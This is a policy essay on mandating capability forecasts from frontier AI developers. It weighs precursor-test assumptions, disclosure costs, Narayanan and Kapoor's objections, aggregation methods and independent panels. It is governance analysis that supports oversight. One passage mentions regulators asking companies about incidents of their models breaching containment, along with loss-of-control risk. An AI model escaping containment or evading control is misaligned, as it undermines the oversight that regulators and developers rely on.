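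It isn't clear how large the company's advantage is. In February 2023, an outside forecaster used scaling laws and public facts about earlier models to predict what GPT-4 would be like. OpenAI, with full access to its own data, had also predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from smaller models. The outsider lacked that data, but in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* judged that the predictions of the model's loss (a measure of its errors in predicting text) and of some of its capabilities had been fairly accurate. However, loss is easier to predict than a skill such as breaking into a network. *Declare and Justify* quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called predicting a model's capabilities before training "a fun guessing game". A regulator gains less from asking for a developer's forecasts if the developer is guessing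 too.

A developer also has less of an advantage in forecasting once the public can use its model, because people outside the company find ways to improve the model's performance by giving it better tools or more computing power for each task. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) proposes that researchers and companies forecast the gap between a basic model and its enhanced versions, as an early sign of when models may cross a danger threshold, and that developers watch public code repositories, research papers and social media for new techniques. A forecast that covered only the company's own improvements could overestimate how long a model will take to cross that threshold.

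### Assumptions on the record

*Declare and Justify*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly examines safety claims that rest on tests. To support a claim that a future model will be safe, a company usually tests for precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. If no model has the easier skill, the company continues development.

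Suppose the invented developer says its next model will not reach cyber level 3 because its current model cannot take over a simulated network of 50 machines, let alone 200. Barnett and Thiergart would have it state and defend seven assumptions. Three of them, about threats, test tasks and drawing out a model's abilities, also apply to tests of existing models. The other four concern the step from the current model to the next:

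- A model has to acquire the easier skill before the dangerous one.
- The gap between the two skills is wide enough for a test to catch the first before the second appears.
- It is tracking everything that could improve the next model, including data and algorithms as well as computing power.
- Its method for turning all this into a prediction is accurate.

The assumption about the gap shows why it helps to write assumptions down. If the developer repeats the test each time it quadruples its computing power, but the dangerous skill appears after only a doubling, the model can gain both skills between two tests. The developer may not have noticed that it was relying on the gap. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently predict how large such a gap will be, or whether there will be one, because both skills might come from the same underlying improvement.

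They want developers to publish their assumptions unless that would be unsafe, for example because it would alert attackers to a new method, and they want outside experts to review them. Reviewers can assess the reasoning behind an assumption, and a forecast also lets them check the assumption against what happens. Suppose a developer gives December 2027 as its median date for reaching a capability level and states that it expects algorithms to become three times more efficient each year. If it reaches that level in June 2027, reviewers can check whether algorithms improved faster than expected. If the developer had recorded only the date, reviewers would know that the level was reached early but would have little idea why.

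Reviewers also need a clear definition of the event being forecast. In 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* noted that Anthropic expected to reach AI Safety Level 4, one of its own danger levels, within two years, but had not yet specified which capabilities would place a model at that level. Companies also need to disclose enough about the result for reviewers to score the forecast. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, which reviews an outside forecaster's predictions, could not score all of them because OpenAI had published so little about the model's size and training. A mandate would have the same problem if it collected forecasts but not outcomes.

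Barnett and Thiergart think that regulation could stop development when a company fails to justify its assumptions, and that several of these assumptions cannot be justified today. Many supporters of a forecast mandate may not want to go that far, but those who want only a forecast have to explain why a company should be allowed to continue on assumptions it cannot defend. One answer is that developers have no track record yet, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and can build one only by making forecasts.

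### Forecasts that companies already make

A mandate would require less new work than it may seem, because safety policies already depend on assumptions about the speed of progress, as Google DeepMind's first testing schedule did. For example, a company might measure danger by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose the company treats 40 hours as dangerous, allows work to continue while its best model is at or below 10 hours, and tests every six months. This schedule assumes that the time horizon will double at most twice between tests. A model that starts at 10 hours reaches 40 just as the next test is due if the time horizon doubles every three months, but reaches 80 by then if it doubles every two months.

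The company's policy is safe only if the time horizon takes at least three months to double, so it relies on a forecast, though the company might deny this and describe the policy as a testing interval and a safety margin. A regulator could ask the company to state and justify that forecast. The European Commission's Code already expects signatories to consider where research and development trends are heading when they identify risks.

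Deciding to train a large model involves a prediction, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions on a training run without some idea of what it would produce. But that prediction may be about sales or benchmark scores and leave out the model's abilities in hacking and biology.

These hidden forecasts are much easier to make than the ones a mandate might require. The company in the example only has to believe that its models will not improve more than fourfold in six months, and it could have good evidence for this without having any opinion about 2029. So the fact that companies already forecast is a good reason to make them disclose their short-range assumptions, but a weaker reason to make them predict dates several years away.

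### The cost of speaking first

A company that publishes an alarming forecast when its competitors don't may frighten customers, attract regulators and reveal its plans to rivals. Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation, legal liability and the loss of trade secrets among the reasons companies might avoid reporting. They add that a company may refuse to take these risks unless it knows its competitors will too.

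Whether this calls for a law depends on whether each company would report if the others did. Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, only developers that contribute information receive risk and safety information from the others. Suppose reporting alone costs a company €10 million, reporting when everyone else does costs €2 million, and the information from its rivals is worth €5 million. No company wants to report first, but each gains €3 million if they all do. A binding agreement between companies could solve this. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a kind of bond in advance and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith.

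If the rivals' information is worth only €1 million, every company does better by staying out, even when all the others join. An agreement would then be unlikely to last, and only a legal duty would make them join. Forecasts may be closer to this case, because Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information about upcoming training runs only with governments. A company might therefore get nothing from its rivals in return for a forecast based on that information.

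A legal duty removes the penalty only among the companies it covers. A developer outside the EU that sells nothing there could stay silent while European companies report. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends that governments also track AI progress abroad. And if the regulator publishes every forecast, the company with the earliest date will still stand out.

### When the case needs a mandate, a date or publication

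A developer can forecast privately to time its own safeguards. Lead time is an argument for a mandate when someone else has to prepare, such as a cyber agency, or when the company would bear too little of the harm to prepare early voluntarily. Accountability also needs a mandate, because a company that can choose when to forecast can stay silent in the years when it is least sure, making its record look better than it should. Anderljung and colleagues consider self-regulation a useful first step but unlikely to be enough for the most capable models.

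A law can also shield developers from liability and penalize misreporting, which a voluntary scheme cannot. A victim's lawyer might use a forecast such as "20% chance that our model can attack hospitals by May" against the developer that wrote it. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from their reports, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

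Whether regulators need a date is less clear. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would have developers report when capabilities reach a level well below the point where risks become unacceptable. This would warn officials without anyone predicting when the danger will arrive. But the length of the warning depends on the speed of progress. If the reporting level is two doublings below the danger level, officials have 12 months when capabilities double every six months, and four months when they double every two. A safeguard that takes nine months to prepare would be ready in the first case and five months late in the second. Somebody has to estimate the rate, though a regulator with enough test results and skilled staff could do so itself.

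The private-information argument therefore supports a duty to disclose plans and test trends at least as well as it supports a duty to forecast. The regulator would also ask for a dated forecast if it had too few experts to interpret the plans and trends, or if it wanted to know whether the company's engineers interpret the trends as it does. Accountability requires a prediction that can turn out wrong, but the prediction could be of next quarter's test score. The argument about speaking first applies to any sensitive disclosure, whether or not it includes a date.

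Most of the arguments for requiring forecasts do not depend on publishing them immediately. Miles Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, objected even to confidential reporting. He thought the EU should not generally ask for capability forecasts until it had shown it could protect them, because hackers might use poorly protected forecasts to decide which company to attack. He also doubted that policymakers lacked information about the overall pace of progress. But he was less sure about this recommendation than about most of his others, and could see a good argument for making current and expected capabilities fully public.

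Brundage's point about the overall pace is fair, but it does not cover a regulator that wants to know which company will reach a given level first and whether that company's safeguards will be ready. Confidential reports are enough for this purpose. Hospitals and software firms need some public warning to prepare, and a combined industry forecast could provide it without naming a company. Such a forecast might not hide much if only a handful of companies contribute. Kolt and colleagues warn that readers may be able to identify a developer even from an anonymised report because of the tests it describes.

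The public eventually needs to see individual forecasts to hold developers accountable, but the regulator could publish them once the forecast period has passed, when rivals and attackers would learn less from them. The regulator would have to keep them secure until then. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators collect only information they clearly need and set clear rules on how long they keep it, but a regulator that deleted forecasts after a year or two could not score the long-range ones.

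## The case against requiring forecasts

A regulator may gain little from forecasts that are guesses, even if it keeps them secure and scores them years later. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, are among the best-known critics of using guesses about AI in policy. They wrote about forecasts of human extinction, so only part of their argument applies to the dates a mandate would collect. Other objections would hold even if developers forecast fairly well. Officials might trust the numbers too much, forecasting might take experts away from more useful work, and the forecasts might expose secrets or speed up a race between companies.

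### Numbers without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a probability is right, and conclude that none works for extinction caused by AI.

The forecaster could count similar events in the past. A car insurer does this when it prices a policy from the accident records of similar drivers, called a reference class. No class is the single correct one, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Someone asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, at countries that withdrew from international agreements or at forced currency conversions. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution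 and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The forecaster could also deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare large ones are. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need about as much as the human brain, but that assumption has much weaker support than the astronomers' physics, and the estimate doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

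The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, which a forecaster who cannot explain a number might defend by pointing to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if an excellent election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because skill at one kind of question need not carry over to a very different one. They add that scoring rules barely penalise forecasters who exaggerate tiny probabilities, and that estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 100 or more even among people who have studied the subject.

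Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is about the legitimacy of government as well as statistics. A government that restricts people has to justify itself to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government banned companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, it would hurt everyone who stood to benefit from them. An official who could not explain the probability behind the ban could not adequately justify it to those people.

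### How much of this applies to capability dates

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts as academic work, and they say such forecasts may help companies make private decisions. They also think forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, can be useful in policy, and they call these forecasts "more achievable and meaningful". Milestones occur often enough for forecasters to build a track record, and a good record on some milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting others.

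The dates a mandate would require are harder to forecast than a benchmark score but easier than an extinction probability. Developers have a reference class, the test results of earlier models, but they have to choose which results to use. Suppose the invented developer's best model has a time horizon of 10 hours and the danger level is 80 hours, three doublings away. If the time horizon has doubled every four months over the past two years but every seven months over the past six years, the recent trend puts the danger level 12 months away and the longer one puts it 21 months away. The two dates are nine months apart, which is as long as the developer needs to build its main safeguard, and it cannot tell from the data alone which trend will continue.

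The developer's percentiles will therefore include a good deal of judgement. Officials can check this judgement against events within a few years, which they can't do with a judgement about extinction. They lose that advantage if they ask about very unlikely events. Suppose one developer gives a 1% chance of reaching a danger level within three months, and another gives 0.01%. Both will probably go many quarters without reaching it, and officials will have no way to tell which of them understands the risk.

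The strength of the legitimacy objection depends on what the regulator does with a forecast. If it only collects forecasts, developers have some extra work, but no one is stopped from building or using a model. If a forecast above 20% triggers a duty to show safeguards, the developer can hardly call the grounds unreasonable, because its own staff supplied the number. But if the regulator delays the model's release, it would need more than a percentage to justify the delay to the hospitals and small firms that wanted to use the model, because they never agreed to the forecast.

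A milestone forecast can also be accurate but of little use. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, asked whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, and more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% probability. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They prefer forecasts of how well AI will do realistic work, or of its effects on jobs and military spending, though they admit these are harder to define and measure.

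This problem persists even when opponents agree on the milestones. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of the writers behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast. Both groups thought it possible that AI systems would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they disagreed about what this would mean. The AI 2027 writers treated some of the benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. A regulator that received identical benchmark forecasts from both groups would still have to decide whose interpretation to plan for.

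### What a probability adds

Defenders of forecasting point out that officials who avoid numbers still estimate risks, only less clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI is "negligible". One reader may take that word to mean one in a thousand, while another may take it to mean one in a million. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to such phrases, and their answers varied widely. A developer that wrote "unlikely before 2028" in its safety framework would leave officials with the same difficulty.

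Numbers also make it easier to see when opinion is shifting. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate was 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. News outlets published confident articles on both sides during those weeks, so readers would have struggled to tell which way the evidence was moving. A regulator could watch a developer's estimates in a similar way. But one success does not show that such forecasts are reliable, and a developer forecasting a new hacking ability two years ahead may lack the easily recognised event and steady supply of new evidence that these forecasters had.

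A forecaster can also say in advance how new evidence would change the estimate. Suppose the invented developer gives a 50% chance of reaching cyber level 3 this year. It also gives an 80% chance that its next model will take over a simulated network of 50 machines, and says that such a success would raise its estimate for the year to 55%. It must then lower the estimate to 30% if the model fails, because its current estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities:

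0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%

If the developer says that a failure would leave its estimate at 50%, the figures are inconsistent, and officials can ask why before anyone knows the outcome. This partly answers the complaint that a subjective number comes with no explanation. But a developer's figures can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong.

Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, which is also a prediction about an event with no reference class. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This is a reasonable rule for bans and licences, but it is a weaker objection to a duty to report estimates, which restricts developers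 far less.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on AI policy, accepts that experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive and what form it will take, but warns that "delay carries its own risks". LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, argues that governments cannot wait until such systems exist, because they will need years to build the capacity to oversee them. This argument supports hiring and training officials now, but it supports a forecast mandate only if the forecasts would help those officials do their work.

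### Policies that do not need a date

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that work across many possible futures. They call this robustness, meaning that a policy should help, or at least do no harm, even if its main assumptions turn out to be wrong. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis won't work because officials don't know the probabilities and may not even know whether a given restriction would reduce the danger or increase it.

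They also doubt that compromise will help, because the two main fears about AI call for opposite measures. A government that fears a runaway superintelligence will want a few closely watched companies to control the most capable models, while one that fears criminals, monopolies and abusive states will want to spread both power and defensive tools more widely. A government that tries to do some of each may do neither well.

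Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they recommend paying people to report software flaws, using AI to probe the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. These measures would also help against human attackers, so a hospital that repairs its software this year benefits even if no AI ever attacks it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, restrictions on the leading companies would gain defenders a few months at most.

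Forecasts could help an agency decide what to do first, even when the work is worth doing regardless of when new AI capabilities arrive. A cyber agency with enough staff to help 40 hospitals a year has to decide whether to begin with hospitals, water companies or the power grid. It might choose differently if it expected a model that can attack industrial control systems next spring rather than in 2031. But if the power grid is both the most exposed system and the most important, the agency should begin there in either case, and the forecast would not change its decision.

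Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* includes transparency rules for developers and early warning systems among the policies that governments will not regret, however AI turns out. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both groups want information about capability trends to reach the public quickly. Supporting these proposals does not commit anyone to a forecast requirement, because a trend describes what models have already done and neither list mentions dated predictions. Someone who held Narayanan and Kapoor's views could support requiring developers to report test results and leave the forecasting to others.

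In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of harms that have not happened, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A forecast mandate concerns future harms and applies to toolmakers, but a legislature could pass it in the usual way, and developers could keep building and selling models. It would rank low on this scale, near the voluntary pre-release testing that Narayanan and Kapoor think could give defenders more time. It would rank higher if officials could block a model because of a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who propose drastic measures to say where they would stop, and supporters of a mandate could do so by specifying in the law what a forecast may and may not trigger.

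### False confidence

A forecast in an official filing can look like a measurement. The filing might give a 10th-percentile date as precise as 1 May 2027 alongside test scores, even though the developer's staff may have settled on it after an afternoon's discussion. If a minister then quotes the date in a speech, most listeners will never learn how it was chosen.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts express a vague fear of extinction as a precise-looking number, which policymakers then interpret as a vague feeling. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower, so the number did little to help Khan and the experts understand each other.

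A single probability can also hide what kind of uncertainty is behind it. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes uncertainty that further measurement can resolve from uncertainty about how events will unfold. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and a few more observations settled the question. No comparable observation could settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

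Suppose two teams at the invented developer disagree about a new training method. One is convinced it works and gives an 80% chance of reaching cyber level 3 within a year, while the other gives 20%. If management trusts them equally, it reports 50%, and a proper scoring rule rewards that answer. At a second company, both teams say 50% because the result depends on whether a supplier delivers its chips on time. The two filings look identical, but a month of experiments might settle the question at the first company and would not reduce the uncertainty at the second. A regulator that saw only the percentages would not know to ask for the experiments.

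Official filings can be vaguer still. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as systems whose abilities include matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The passage gives no probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out a more precise version of the prediction before assessing it, and was sceptical that it would come true. Readers would prepare very differently depending on whether they took the filing to mean "almost certainly by early 2027" or "more likely than not".

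Forecast dates also change faster than many plans do. When AI 2027 was published in April 2025, its three authors had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. By November they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a post correcting misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed, and a few months later it reported that its timelines had shortened again. Forecasters ought to revise their estimates when they learn something, but an agency that based a five-year programme on the original dates would have had to rethink it twice within about a year.

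A late median can also give a company an excuse to wait. Suppose a developer reports on 1 January 2027 that it has a 10% chance of reaching a danger level by October and a 50% chance by 2030. An executive who wants to save money can point to 2030. Yet in the earlier example, hiring more security staff was worth the cost at any probability above 2%, so the 10% chance by October justifies hiring them now. Even a careful forecast can soon prove to have underestimated progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that their mid-January prediction of how long a software task AI would manage that year already looked clearly too low by early March.

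A better form could prevent some of these mistakes. A regulator could refuse single dates and require developers to list the 10th percentile first, because urgent safeguards should be ready by that date. It could also ask whether the developer's experts disagreed and what evidence would settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say forecasters should explain their process and evidence clearly enough for policymakers to decide whether the justification is adequate.

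The form could also show how the developer's earlier forecasts turned out. Suppose a developer has given ranges for eight quarterly test scores, each with a stated 80% chance of containing the result, and only four ranges contained it. If the eight results were independent, a well-calibrated developer would get four or fewer right only about 6% of the time, so officials could reasonably treat this developer's next range as too narrow. But a new developer would have no such record, and officials in a hurry may still copy only the median into a briefing.

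### Time taken from other work

The people best able to forecast a model's hacking skill are often the people who test it and fix the flaws they find. Defending a predicted date to lawyers and regulators would take time away from that work. Nobody seems to have published this objection to forecasting requirements specifically. Brundage's objections to forecasts in the EU Code concerned security and the forecasts' value to policymakers.

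The burden of a forecasting requirement depends on how much work each forecast takes. Suppose a developer must cover four risks and update each estimate twice a year, and that each update takes two people three weeks, including legal review. That is 48 weeks of work a year, or about one full-time employee. A company with 12 people testing for dangerous capabilities would lose about 8% of their time, and one with three would lose a third. Small developers would lose a larger share because most of the work is the same whatever the size of the company.

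Developers could spend the time that forecasting takes on useful tests instead. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. They took the result as an early warning that people might use such agents to flood app stores with spam, and told Apple a month before publishing the result. They did not need a forecast to give that warning. However, the ability already existed when they found it, and a month is too short to put many safeguards in place.

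Testing and forecasting also overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to give their assessment teams enough resources and discusses leading indicators that can give early warning of new capabilities. A team that already tracks such indicators has done much of the work behind a forecast, so a forecasting requirement would mostly add writing, legal review and meetings. A regulator could limit this added work by capping the length of the filing and accepting a one-line explanation when an estimate hasn't changed. Limiting the work would be harder for a company with no such indicators, although that company may also have the most to learn from building them.

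A duty like the EU's would not cover most small AI firms. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would therefore not normally have to file a forecast. The burden would fall on smaller companies that train large models, and their number could grow quickly if the computing threshold stays where it is. Regulators could let a company well behind the leaders file a shorter forecast. Such a company can often see from its rivals' released models what its own may be able to do in a year, so its forecast should be easier to make.

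### Secrets, lawsuits and races

A forecast can reveal confidential information about a company's progress. If a company moves its median date six months earlier, rivals can infer that an experiment went well or that the company has secured more chips. If it also has to give reasons, it may reveal which experiment. Filing forecasts confidentially solves most of this problem, but each official who reads a forecast could leak it or have their computer hacked. To protect the most sensitive details, a regulator could inspect the company's reasoning at the company's offices and keep only the forecast's percentiles.

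Lawyers could use a forecast against the company that made it, so under a voluntary scheme a company can protect itself by not forecasting. A mandate removes that option, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to rewrite every estimate in the vaguest terms the rules allow. Safe harbours like those Kolt and colleagues propose would reduce that pressure, but they would have to leave companies liable for failing to act on their forecasts. Otherwise, a developer could forecast a disaster, do nothing about it, and still be protected.

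Published forecasts might also make companies race. Suppose a company plans to finish a model in September and test it for three months before a December release. If its managers read that a rival expects to have an equally capable model by October, they may cut the testing to one month to stay ahead. The rival may see the new schedule and do the same, leaving both companies with less testing and neither with a lead. Governments could react similarly to forecasts from companies in a rival country.

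Companies already guess at each other's progress, and a published forecast could show that a rival is further behind than they feared. If a company expected a rival to reach some capability in June, and the rival honestly forecast October, the company would think it had four more months. Publishing forecasts therefore speeds up a race when companies underestimate their rivals and slows it when they overestimate them, provided they believe the forecasts. Combining the forecasts or delaying their publication would avoid much of this effect.

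In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, proponents of both views warn that very rapid progress inside a company could be catastrophic if nobody outside knew about it, because secrecy would prevent the oversight and coordination that might be needed. With confidential forecasts, the regulator would at least know that a company expected such progress, and the company's rivals would not learn the date.

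## Alternatives to forecasts by each developer

A regulator can seek early warning of dangerous models without asking every developer for its own dated forecast. It could merge the developers' answers into one estimate, ask outsiders to forecast instead, run AI forecasters inside the companies, or drop dates and rely on tests. These proposals address some of the objections to a mandate, but each has drawbacks, and rules without dates still depend on an unstated forecast.

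### One forecast for the industry

On 27 March 2026, the AI Office discussed the idea of a combined forecast with the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. The companies that signed the EU Code set up the taskforce to help them apply the Code coherently, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, gave an introduction. Each company would answer the same questions about the risks that the Code specifies, perhaps twice a year, and the organisers would remove the names and combine the answers. Companies could then use the result in their own risk assessments, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary by a digital-policy project.

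Asking every company the same questions would make their answers comparable, which they aren't when each company defines its own tiers. If two companies answer a question about the same simulated network of 200 machines, any difference between their answers reflects what they expect their models to do.

The signatories asked how often they would have to answer and how the exercise would relate to complying with the Code. Twice a year may be too seldom, because if time horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold between rounds. The organisers could ask companies to report any large change of mind as soon as it happens.

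The timeline clause lets a company draw on forecasts made with others, so a combined forecast could support the company's own estimate. It could hardly replace that estimate, because the clause is about when that company will have a more dangerous model. A company that expects to reach its next tier in March cannot comply by reporting an industry median of November.

The AI Office does not seem to have announced a decision. The taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes talks about monitoring models after release, copyright and "marginal-risk" clauses, but does not mention forecasts. The meeting closed with an overview of current initiatives, which may have included the forecasting exercise.

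The marginal-risk clauses could become a problem for a combined forecast. They let a company consider going further with its own models because competitors are releasing potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, but a company might still cite an industry forecast that rivals will reach the next tier by summer and argue that its own model therefore adds little danger. An anonymous forecast is poor evidence for that claim because it doesn't identify the rival or describe the rival's safeguards. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), a German trade article, notes that the AI Office has not yet decided how to judge whether a competitor's model is less safe.

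The forecast would also cover only part of the industry, because neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek is on the Commission's list of signatories. Signatories could still guess when those companies will reach a given level, but only from public information, as anyone else can.

### Mean or median

Suppose five companies each state the probability that at least one company in the world will have a model at cyber level 3 by the end of 2027. Company E has just seen an experimental result that the other four don't know about. The table gives hypothetical answers, first when E is honest and then when it hides what it knows.

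| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E is honest | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 90% | 35% | 25% |
| E hides its result | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 30% | 23% | 25% |

E's lie can lower the mean by 12 points, but it has no effect on the median. The median therefore protects the forecast from one company that exaggerates or conceals. But using the median also discards the answer of one company that is right, and in the first row that answer is the most valuable of the five. A regulator that published only "25%" would omit that company's warning.

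Some forecasters average the odds instead of the probabilities, using the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five odds multiplied together). For the honest answers, this gives 34%, compared with 35% for the ordinary mean. If E says 99.9% instead of 90%, the ordinary mean rises only to 37%, while the odds-based figure rises to 57%. This method suits a group in which people say 99.9% only when they have good reason. With five companies and no track records, it gives the most confident company a great deal of influence over the result.

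Probabilities for a fixed date are also easier to combine than dates. If four companies name a year and the fifth answers "never", the answers have no average.

The wording of the question matters more than the method. Suppose the companies had given the same five numbers when asked whether their *own* models would reach the level by the end of 2027. The chance that at least one company gets there would then be at least 90%, because E alone has a 90% chance, and about 96% if the five were independent. A hospital preparing for attacks needs this combined chance rather than the mean of 35%, which describes a typical company. The organisers would therefore have to ask about "any company", or collect the individual estimates and report the chance that at least one company succeeds.

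### What anonymity protects and what it loses

Anonymity removes much of the risk of being the first to give a forecast. E can say 90% without alarming its customers, and a victim's lawyer can't easily quote the figure against it. Rivals learn that somebody expects fast progress, but they can't be sure who.

With only five companies, publishing the mean does little to hide each company's forecast. If the mean is 35%, company A can subtract its own 10% and work out that the other four average 41%. If A, B, C and D share their answers, they can calculate E's exactly. Repeated forecasts reveal more. If the mean rises from 23% to 35% between rounds, the five answers have risen by a total of 60 points, and a well-informed reader may guess which company's answer rose. Publishing the median would reveal less than publishing the mean.

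Full anonymity also makes it impossible to hold a company to its forecast, so a company could answer carelessly for years without consequences. If the AI Office doesn't know which company said 90%, it can't ask that company for its reasons or check whether its safeguards will be ready. It also can't compare E's answer with the estimate in E's safety framework, or give more weight to companies that have forecast well before.

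An outside body could record which company gave each forecast and keep the names confidential. It could score each company's forecasts, share the score privately with that company, and publish the median and the highest answer. For the invented forecast, readers would see "25%, highest 90%". The AI Office would then know that one company was much more worried than the rest, and with only five companies, it could question them all to find out why.

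### Forecasts by outsiders

A regulator could also leave the forecasting to an independent panel, a government safety institute or a prediction platform, and require developers only to report facts such as test scores, computing power and training plans. Officials can check these facts, whereas it is hard to verify what a company believes. Sarma and colleagues favour independent forecasters, so they would have reason to support this arrangement.

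Governments already receive independent forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD for its scenarios and forecasts, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins points out. But the report provides general evidence for many governments, and isn't designed to help a single regulator predict which company will reach a danger level at a particular time.

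The EU has a body that could take on that job. The AI Act's scientific panel consists of independent experts who have served in a personal capacity since June 2026, and its tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every time the companies' models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. On 23 November the panel discussed its first work on evaluations and on four groups of risks, including cyber risk and loss of control. The Commission's account doesn't mention forecasting, although it says members could propose topics.

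The panel's questions show how experts and the AI Office might divide the work. The experts decide what they need to know, the Office uses its legal powers to get it, and the experts interpret the answers. The Office began using those powers soon after they took effect. On 24 August it sent leading AI companies formal requests for details of their security practices, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*.

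The data such a panel receives would limit the accuracy of its forecasts. Suppose a developer reports time horizons of 5, 10 and 20 hours for three models that it finished four months apart. The panel projects that the developer will reach the danger level of 80 hours after two more doublings, in eight months. But the developer has a new training method that doubled the time horizon in two months in a small trial. If the method works at full scale, the developer will reach 80 hours in four months. The panel's forecast would be four months too late even though every figure the developer supplied was true. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to report unpublished experiments, which are among a company's most closely guarded secrets. A developer's own forecast could take the trial into account without describing it.

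A panel might avoid collecting such material by studying it inside the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts to advise the AI Office on "embedded evaluations" of the most capable models. If the term means evaluations by outsiders working within the companies, those evaluators could read about the trial there and give the panel only their estimate.

Prediction platforms such as Metaculus are cheaper than a panel and can update every day, but they can't share secret test results with their many users. Markets, where people bet money on an outcome, also need a lot of trading on each question before the price is informative, and few traders may care about the third hacking tier of a single company. Companies could run markets among their own staff, who know about the unpublished experiments, and give them money that they have to bet. Some employees can also influence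 the result, for instance by delaying a test, so the organisers would have to bar them from betting on it.

### Forecasts that trigger a pause

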